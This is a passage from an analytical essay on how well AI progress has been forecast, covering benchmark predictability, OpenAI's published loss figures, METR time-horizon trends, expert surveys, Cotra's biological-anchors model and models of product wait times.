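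Averages are easier to forecast than single tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024), of Epoch AI, measured how accurately scores could be predicted after a tenfold increase in compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. An 18-point difference could easily determine whether a product works, and a company usually cares about one task rather than the average of many.

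Schaeffer and colleagues described another reason in 2024 why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.40. It answers correctly if the three wrong options have 0.20 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.45. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases, so a forecaster also has to predict how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options, which is much less regular than the loss.

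In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) got better results by using other test scores as well as compute. They compared about a hundred public models and found that a few underlying measures of ability explained most of the differences between them. From these measures they could predict several supposedly emergent abilities and how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published data and found that performance followed the expected smooth relation in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

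All of this work deals with scaling up a known kind of model. Changes in method are harder to predict. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted results from the following six months. On three of the measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two straight lines described it best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

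That description was available only after reasoning models existed, so a forecaster at the start of 2024 could have drawn the first line but not the second. Even with both lines, Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate, because several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines. Their forecasts are similar for the next six months but very different after that. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not trained models for such conditions.

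An accurate forecast of a benchmark score can still mislead a planner about how useful an AI system will be. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI published its models' losses in a November 2026 post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, Jakub Pachocki wrote that the company had used loss as its main measure of progress for years, and he proposed basing common limits on AI development partly on loss. He accepted that the figures would help competitors judge OpenAI's progress.

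Pachocki matched several values of the loss with what the models could do:

| Model | Loss | Equally likely tokens | Ability Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | A run of new mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

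Much of any program is easy to predict, such as the bracket that closes an expression, so improvement may be concentrated in the difficult parts. The differences in the third column (e raised to the power of the loss) can therefore look small even if the model has improved a lot on those parts. Suppose nine tokens in ten are already certain. If the average loss falls by 0.15, the loss on the remaining tokens falls by an average of 1.5, and the model gives the right answer there about 4.5 times as much probability as before.

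The mathematical results came abruptly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year to evaluate them. When researchers switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to produce what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results. Staff who had worked in mathematics saw one solution after another appear in a single Slack thread.

Pachocki stressed that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but said he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The author Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

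A mathematical proof is like the ten-step problem, but it has many more steps, and an argument that fails halfway gets no credit. A model that improves steadily at each step could therefore suddenly start producing complete proofs. This may be part of the explanation, but OpenAI could not have used it in 2025 to predict the loss at which a model would solve open problems, because nobody knew how many steps those problems needed or how reliable each step had to be.

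It is also uncertain how much of the change was caused by the lower loss. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but points out that nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so loss and mathematical ability would improve together even if the link between them were weak. OpenAI's models also differ in how much training they get after pretraining.

### What the figures leave out

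Pachocki acknowledged that this later training is the largest omission. IT之家 reports that Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, found the same mismatch between loss and ability in his company's models as in OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

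Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. He and Pachocki disagree about how much of the final product this forecast covers. A team could correctly predict its next model's loss but badly underestimate the model's usefulness if a new way of training it to reason worked better than expected.

The figures also cover only OpenAI's own code, and Pachocki gave none for GPT-2 or GPT-3. Loss on code is a poor guide to those models' general ability because of the data they were trained on, and the same could be true of later models to a lesser degree. If a developer adds more code to the training data, loss on code will fall even if the model gets no better at law or medicine. For this reason, Patel and Han used a set of tests instead of loss to compare models trained on different text, although this made the results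 noisier.

Companies can compare their models if they agree on the details. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base uses the same tokens as OpenAI's models, and OpenAI allowed Microsoft to test MAI-2 Base on the same code. It scored 0.819, which Microsoft describes as close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

The last stated problem is that nobody knows the floor, the constant E in a scaling law. It is difficult to estimate even from many controlled runs. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 for their text, but when researchers at Epoch AI refitted data from the same experiments in 2024, they got 1.82.

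This matters for judging how large an improvement is. Take a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76, and use the invented exponent b = 0.15 from the first section. Effective compute must then grow by a factor of ((0.90 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/b):

| Assumed floor E | Share of removable loss removed | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% | about 6× |
| 0.5 | 35% | about 18× |
| 0.7 | 70% | about 3,000× |

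In a real fit, the exponent would change along with the floor, so the true range may be narrower. Even so, the same fall of 0.14 could be an ordinary improvement or an enormous one. Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, a straight line through past losses would understate that increase.

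### Why loss fell faster in 2026

The sevenfold acceleration in early 2026 that Cotra and Denain calculated for METR is based on results from at most 13 models, and they left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a four- to tenfold acceleration.

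The predicted dates depend heavily on which slope is used. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, but just under one year at the later rate of 0.156. Going from 0.76 to the range in which Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities would take about three years at the earlier rate and about five or six months at the later one. If the earlier rate is right but progress speeds up by a factor of four to ten, that second step could take anywhere from three to eleven months.

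Zvi Mowshowitz doubts Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but considers it possible because OpenAI held out little data. According to Techkoll, METR judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it was already falling before then, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. Anthropic measured loss on different data, so a quirk in OpenAI's code cannot explain both changes, though it could explain some of the difference in size between them.

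A second puzzle is that broad indexes of capability show no matching break in early 2026. On 5 December METR suggested an explanation in a note it labelled as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they turn extra output into better answers. Better use of extra output could have raised test scores before 2026 while loss hardly moved, and better text prediction could have driven the gains afterwards. Total capability might then rise fairly steadily even though its sources changed.

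OpenAI attributes less of the faster fall to automation than to its long-term investments in research and compute, but it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw offers a more mundane explanation that is compatible with this. Many people believe that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements accumulated in the meantime, and then used computing power that it couldn't exploit before. gw thinks other explanations should have to beat this one, but does not claim that it is certainly right.

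If gw is right, the two slopes show when OpenAI put improvements into a model, and the research itself may have moved at a steadier pace. From GPT-4 to the model with a loss of 0.76, loss fell on average by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate and less than a third of the fast one. A forecast based only on the flat years would have been far too cautious. Extending the 2026 slope for several years assumes that OpenAI can keep finding improvements as fast as it worked through its backlog.

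### How much AI speeds up AI research

The automation OpenAI mentions would change forecasts more than a backlog would, because a backlog runs out. The most detailed outside evidence on this automation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models.

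METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's capability index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways to do the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

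METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Bot Mutiny gives its guess as perhaps 80%. If the rate of progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR was much less sure about late 2025, when other causes probably played a large part. Researchers told it that AI mostly assisted people and rarely made important contributions entirely on its own, though there were signs this would change.

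In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause. OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in pace in the second half of 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were then too weak to explain it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace rose by about the same amount. On this view, Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI.

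The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A new training method should raise the rate of progress once, making the line steeper but still straight. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper. The public data are too sparse to tell which is happening, though nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the change. METR had better data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the conclusions harder to check. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

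Estimates of individual researchers' productivity do not settle the question either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were around 12 times as productive with the company's most capable internal model as without AI. These estimates could still be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If AI made half of a project 12 times faster but left the other half unchanged because people still had to wait for training runs, the whole project would go only 1.85 times faster.

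Experiments would be more reliable than people's own estimates, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) found in February that many software developers would no longer take part in a study that required them to do some of their work without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the study will underestimate the benefit. Some participants also had several AI agents working at once, so it was unclear how much time they had spent on any one task. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but could not say by how much.

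Progress on well-specified tasks may also overstate progress in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. METR's estimate for Anthropic does not cover real projects, which have unclear goals and no automatic check at the end.

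METR saw no bottleneck in data, ideas or compute for experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although the compute-bottleneck argument predicts one in compute. It was not confident in this, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

Pachocki thinks a sharper change is possible. After watching a model go quickly from failing at open mathematical problems to solving them, he wrote that something similar could conceivably happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which may slow it down, but its researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. Extending the losses of 2026 in a straight line will give dates that are too late if he is right, or too early if OpenAI has mainly been using up two years of delayed improvements.

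## Forecasts checked against what happened

We can now compare several forecasts made since 2016 with what happened. A forecaster who was wrong may have misjudged computing power, algorithms, or what the two would make possible, and for the mid-2010s claim the kind of error matters more than its size. People write about spectacular failures more often than about forecasts that came true. The best protection against this bias is a list of predictions that someone recorded in advance and later scored in full, and one such list exists.

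### Bengio's two dates

IBM's interview with Bengio is undated but probably took place in late 2016 or 2017. According to the introduction, he had recently begun working with entrepreneurs at Element AI, which he co-founded in October 2016. When the interviewer asked which areas of deep learning would be ready for widespread use within five years, Bengio chose systems that understand and generate language well. He expected unsupervised learning to take longer, arriving after "many years of patient, fundamental research".

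OpenAI released ChatGPT, which soon had a mass audience, on 30 November 2022, five years after Bengio's 2017 forecast. His date for language was therefore about right, even if the forecast required widespread use and not just a good test score. His expectation for unsupervised learning was wrong almost immediately, at least for text, because OpenAI released its first GPT in June 2018 and ChatGPT depended on the same kind of pretraining.

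His mistake was to think that unsupervised learning needed new algorithms. An objective he had used himself in 2000 turned out to be enough. When asked what kept computers from reasoning like adults, he mentioned the need "to scale the current approaches", but he did not suggest that scale might also solve the problem of learning without labels.

His early 2016 remark to Beyer that unsupervised learning might take decades is harder to check. He was describing machines that work like "little scientists", forming explanations of the world and predicting what will happen next. Even two decades would run until 2036, and there is no agreed test for this ability.

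### What researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of the 1,634 people they contacted replied. Each respondent considered a few of the survey's 32 specific milestones. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Grace and colleagues combined the answers to estimate the year by which each milestone had an even chance of being feasible.

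Levermore (2023) marked all 32 milestones in February 2023. The table shows most of those that concern language, together with two in mathematics.

| Milestone | Even chance by | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2023 | Yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Yes |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Yes |
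| Translate as well as a bilingual person who is not a translator | 2024 | No |
| Do the work of a telephone banking operator | 2024 | No |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | Yes |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | Yes |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | No |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2049 | No |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | No |
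| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | No |

AI systems could answer open-ended questions at least three years earlier than forecast. Some of Levermore's negative verdicts were soon outdated, because OpenAI released GPT-4 a month later and current models can easily translate most texts or write a school essay. The researchers predicted these two milestones for 2024 and 2026, which was probably a little too late.

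Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 milestones to be met by then. He judged that ten had been, with a 90% interval of seven to 15. Milestones in text generation and programming were met sooner than the researchers expected, while those in robotics and game playing took longer. For example, they had given even odds that a robot would fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by 2022, and that a program would beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2019. Levermore counted neither as achieved. However, he looked for public demonstrations, and a laboratory may have been able to meet some of the remaining milestones but not tried to.

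He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the penalty is 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. The researchers scored 0.21, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had shortened their time estimates by the same factor.

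This score is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 milestones would be met, and gave all 32 the same 31% chance, would have scored 0.215. The researchers predicted the overall amount of progress well, but their forecasts gave little indication of which milestones would be met. They did have some idea, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. His method of rounding probabilities also made their score slightly worse than it should have been.

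Grace and colleagues had expected something like this. They wrote that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but that long-run progress in many fields has been "impressively regular", citing Farmer and Lafond.

### Mathematics came decades early

The largest errors concern mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, when they had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. The respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to prove theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years. They expected long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, to take 27 years, or until 2050. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about 24 years earlier than forecast. Alpöge guided the approach, so a strict judge might not give the AI full credit,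 but this can hardly account for an error of 24 years.

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress in an earlier tournament too. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad academic test. The best MATH score at the time was about 7%, and the forecasters' median prediction was about 13%. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the actual score was about 50%. They did better on MMLU, predicting 57% against an actual score of 67.5%.

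The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a version of the large language model PaLM trained further on mathematical and scientific text. Minerva attempted each problem many times and chose its most common answer. Compute, data and method all contributed to the result, so the forecasting error can't be attributed to only one of them. The forecasters had underestimated what existing kinds of language model could do with suitable data and repeated attempts.

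### Dates for human-level AI

The surveys also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the combined forecast was an even chance by 2061. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the date was 2060 in a survey in late 2019, and it was 2060 again in the 2022 survey. It moved to 2047 in 2023.

The forecast hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared in those years. It then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release. Most of the technical advance behind ChatGPT was already public in 2022, so researchers may have needed to see what ChatGPT could do before they changed their forecasts.

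The wording of the question had an even larger effect. In 2023, people asked to name the year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. When people were asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined date was 2116. Dates for particular milestones were steadier. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average change of one year.

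None of these long-range dates has arrived, so nobody can check the forecasts yet. They do show that a planner can learn little from a single forecast year in a survey.

### Did researchers underrate compute?

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), some respondents estimated how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade with fewer resources. Computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in that time. If it had become only five times cheaper, roughly half as much progress on a logarithmic scale, the median respondent thought AI would have advanced 50% less. The median answer was also 50% for half as much progress in algorithms, 40% for half as much effort on datasets or half the funding, and 30% for half as much researcher effort.

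On this evidence, the machine learning community of 2016 considered computing power and algorithms about equally important to past progress. In 2023, respondents thought that progress would have suffered most if hardware costs had fallen more slowly, and least if there had been less researcher effort or algorithmic progress. But the answers for all five inputs were fairly close together, and individual views varied widely. So many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

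Alex Irpan, who worked on machine learning for robots, described a similar change of mind in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). In 2015, Irpan had guessed that half of the remaining progress towards general AI would come from compute and half from algorithms. By 2020, the guess was 65% compute and 35% algorithms. Irpan also moved the date for a 50% chance of general AI from 2050 to 2045, and the date for a 10% chance from 2045 to 2035.

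A main reason was that unsupervised learning had improved "way faster than I expected". Irpan had thought that the need for labelled data would hold the field back. A company can make a model ten times larger without hiring ten times as many people, but labelling ten times as much data would require them. From the scaling laws then available, Irpan calculated that a model ten times larger needed between four and 50 times as much data. If people had to label all of it, progress would soon become very expensive. GPT-3 was trained on unlabelled web text, which removed much of this obstacle.

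Like Bengio, Irpan had expected learning without labels to take longer and had overlooked how far it could go with more compute. But Irpan also reported overestimating some progress. Transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another, had improved more slowly than expected. Irpan responded by moving the range between the 10% and 90% dates earlier and widening it from 25 years to 35.

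Irpan had also left out improvements in researchers' tools, such as better programming libraries. If ten parts of the research process each become 1.26 times better and the gains multiply, the whole process improves about tenfold without any breakthrough. Someone who judges the future by how hard research feels with current tools will miss these gains.

### The biological-anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a much more elaborate version of the kind of calculation LeCun had made in 2016. Her biological-anchors model estimates how much compute it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train an AI system that could transform the economy, then projects when effective compute will reach that amount. The estimates of the compute needed are based on biology. One uses the computation a human brain performs, and another uses all the computation in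 animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Cotra's weighted average of several such anchors gave a median date in the early 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses a 2025 assessment by John Crox to compare Cotra's assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's later estimates. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox's figures put actual growth at 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and the price of computing but left out the growing length of training runs. Her larger error was in algorithms, which she assumed would improve by about 30% a year. The later estimate was 200%, a threefold improvement each year.

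These figures imply that Cotra expected training compute to grow by about 2.8 times a year, while it grew by about 3.6 times. Alexander describes the distance the model had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². If each growth rate stayed constant, correcting the two errors separately would have these effects:

| Rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
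|---|---|---|
| Cotra's for both | 3.6× | 22 |
| Compute corrected | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, the date moved to 2030.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found a halving time of 16 months. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test they are targeting than on a broad ability nobody has yet achieved. An improvement of 30% a year means halving about every 32 months, roughly half as fast as in the study. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model and spent less time on it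 than on any other main component.

How much of Cotra's error came from algorithms is less certain than the review suggests, because the "actual" rate of algorithmic progress is itself an estimate, with the very wide intervals described earlier. If algorithms improved by only 1.5 times a year (the low end of the range Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published) and training compute grew fivefold (Epoch AI's current estimate for leading language models), algorithms would account for only about a fifth of the error. It is safer to say that she underestimated the growth of effective compute, probably mostly because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

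The headline forecast of the 2050s has not been proven wrong either, since that decade is still far away. Alexander judges it implausible because informed observers in 2026 expect general AI sooner, but they could also be wrong.

Critics disagree about what the error shows. Alexander thinks the model came close to a useful forecast but one bad parameter spoiled it. A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten review suggested that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that Cotra might have adjusted some other number if the algorithmic rate had been higher. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress. The commenter pointed out that she shortened her timelines in 2022 by making about five other changes to the model, so it could have produced an earlier date.

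*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects the method itself, which multiplies rough guesses together. This can work well if each guess is off by only a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel. With five such guesses, the result is typically off by a factor of about 4.6. But if one guess has no connection with reality, careful treatment of the others can't make the answer reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar objection and expected new methods to upset the calculation. The essay argues that reasoning models were such a change. Alexander considers them too small a change to explain much of the error, given the twelve orders of magnitude involved.

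David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, found a different weakness in Cotra's model, which was meant to track progress in algorithms but had a starting point that barely depended on them. Cotra estimated how inefficient the algorithms of 2020 were compared with the brain by looking at how other human inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She would have reached much the same figure 20 years earlier or later.

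Epoch AI built a similar model in 2023 but derived the compute requirement from language models' scaling laws instead of biology. Its median date was 2029, and its 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. It started from the rate of algorithmic progress that Erdil and Besiroglu had measured in image recognition, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI revised its assumptions about algorithmic progress twice within a few months of publication. The model's median is more than 20 years earlier than Cotra's, partly because it assumes faster algorithmic progress and partly because it estimates the compute requirement differently.

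### Extending METR's time horizon

Extending a trend in what AI can do is simpler than forecasting compute and algorithms separately. For years this was difficult because no test stayed useful long enough. Progress on one test is also a poor guide to progress on another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 could have estimated the 2015 scores, but not anticipated that reading comprehension would start improving rapidly after 2016.

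METR's answer was to measure tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour, and the record since 2019 showed it doubling every seven months. Someone who extended that trend by 20 months would have expected

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) then reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer set of tasks. At the old pace, models would have reached 27 hours around December 2027, so they were about 13 months early.

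A better forecast was available at the time. METR had noted in its original report that progress might have accelerated in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), that report suggested a doubling time of three to five months, based on only six models. The faster trend would have given a forecast of 16 to about 100 hours for November 2026, a range that includes the result. The forecaster had to decide whether six data points justified abandoning a six-year trend.

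*METR Time Horizons* confirmed the faster pace in early 2026, with a doubling about every 3.5 months. Its best guess was that growth would slow during 2026 and return to the old pace in 2027, once developers could no longer increase reinforcement learning so cheaply. By November there was no sign of a slowdown, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of that year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from five hours for a model released less than three months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours.

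The January forecast was very accurate and the revision much too high, judged by METR's November figure of 27 hours. The comparison is not exact, because METR had changed its tasks and Cotra's forecast was about the older kind. The February estimate was also a weak reason for such a large revision, because its 95% interval ran from five to 66 hours. The interval was that wide because Opus 4.6 could solve many of METR's hardest tasks, and METR had too few tasks beyond those to find the model's limit. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR warned readers on Twitter to take the noise in the estimate seriously.

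The human completion times used in the measurement are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had been timed with people, and that METR estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. A result of 27 hours can therefore rule out the seven-month trend fairly comfortably, but it can't clearly separate a doubling time of three and a half months from one of four and a half.

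### Where the horizon forecast went wrong

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growing compute drove the seven-month trend. In its model, the horizon depends on both compute and algorithms, but the experiments that produce new algorithms also need compute. If this model were complete, a horizon that grew faster than forecast would imply that compute had also grown faster.

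The evidence points more towards algorithms. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year, close to the growth of training compute over the same period. When the horizon began to grow tenfold a year, compute growth did not speed up to match. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the extra growth to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small share of training compute. For a few years, a new way of training thus brought gains that would not have been expected from either the compute trend or the older capability trend.

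The doubling of pace that METR estimated for Anthropic is harder to explain. METR did not attribute it to compute, but according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to normal.

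Even well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. METR's plausible range starts at 1.3. Zvi adds that the estimated doubling in pace came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for its very fast timeline.

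### The same forecasts in the workplace

Ramez Naam's data on AI use inside companies give almost the opposite impression of *AI 2027*. At OpenAI, AI succeeded 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. At Google the figure was about nine minutes. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google figure, and *AI 2027*'s forecast was more than 100 times too high.

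Some of this gap was expected, because METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and it knew a specialist familiar with the work might be up to ten times faster. If the full tenfold difference applies at OpenAI, a gap of about 3.3 times remains. Part of that may come from the unclear goals of real work, which benchmark tasks avoid.

If workplace horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's do, they would make up a 33-fold difference in about 18 months. Naam objects that the workplace figure at OpenAI did not keep that pace between June and October 2026, so the gap widened. Five months at one company is a short record, and the trend may change as quickly as Cotra's forecast did in February. Still, the widening gap is a reason to treat the 27-hour figure as a forecast that came true early on METR's tasks, not yet as a measure of how long an employee can leave an AI system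 to work alone.

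## What the uncertainty does to product timelines

According to the fourth premise, nobody can date a product that depends on algorithms nobody has found yet. But a missing algorithm is only one of the things that can hold a product up. Someone has to find a method that works at all, and someone has to scale it up with enough compute and data. Engineers then have to make it reliable enough for customers, and the company has to test it, get any approval it needs and release it. If each stage starts when the previous one ends, the total wait is

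T = T(method) + T(scaling) + T(reliability) + T(release)

The mid-2010s claim was about the first term. In practice the stages overlap, because a company can test an early version with customers while its researchers are still improving the method.

### Waiting for compute and waiting for an idea

Suppose a product already works in small experiments, and a scaling law suggests that it needs a model trained with 16 times as much compute as today's largest. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is ln 16 / ln g years. At 4.1 times a year, Epoch AI's figure for 2010 to 2024, the wait is about two years. Using either end of Epoch AI's interval changes this by about two months. If the product needs ten times as much compute as estimated, the wait is another 20 months.

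This applies only to a team that can use the largest models. A company that trains its own models on a fixed budget benefits only from better chips. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, it will wait seven years for the same increase.

Now suppose that no method exists, and that each year there is a 10% chance of someone finding one. The chance that the team is still waiting after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to one half after 6.6 years and to one tenth after almost 22. If a manager plans for the median, the breakthrough could easily come five years earlier or 15 years later than planned.

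Also, the remaining wait shrinks with time only for the team waiting for compute. After a year, that team has about one year left. If the other team has waited five years without a breakthrough, its median remaining wait is still 6.6 years, because the yearly chance of a breakthrough stays constant.

Different assumptions give very different waits:

| What the product needs | Median wait | One-in-ten chance of waiting longer than |
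|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough, 10% chance a year | 6.6 years | 22 years |
| One breakthrough, 5% chance a year | 13.5 years | 45 years |
| One breakthrough, 20% chance a year | 3.1 years | 10 years |
| Two breakthroughs, one after the other, 10% a year each | 16 years | 37 years |
| Any one of three independent methods, 10% a year each | 2.2 years | 7 years |
| One breakthrough, with a chance that starts at 10% and rises by two points a year | 5 years | 11 years |

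### Why the chance is rarely constant

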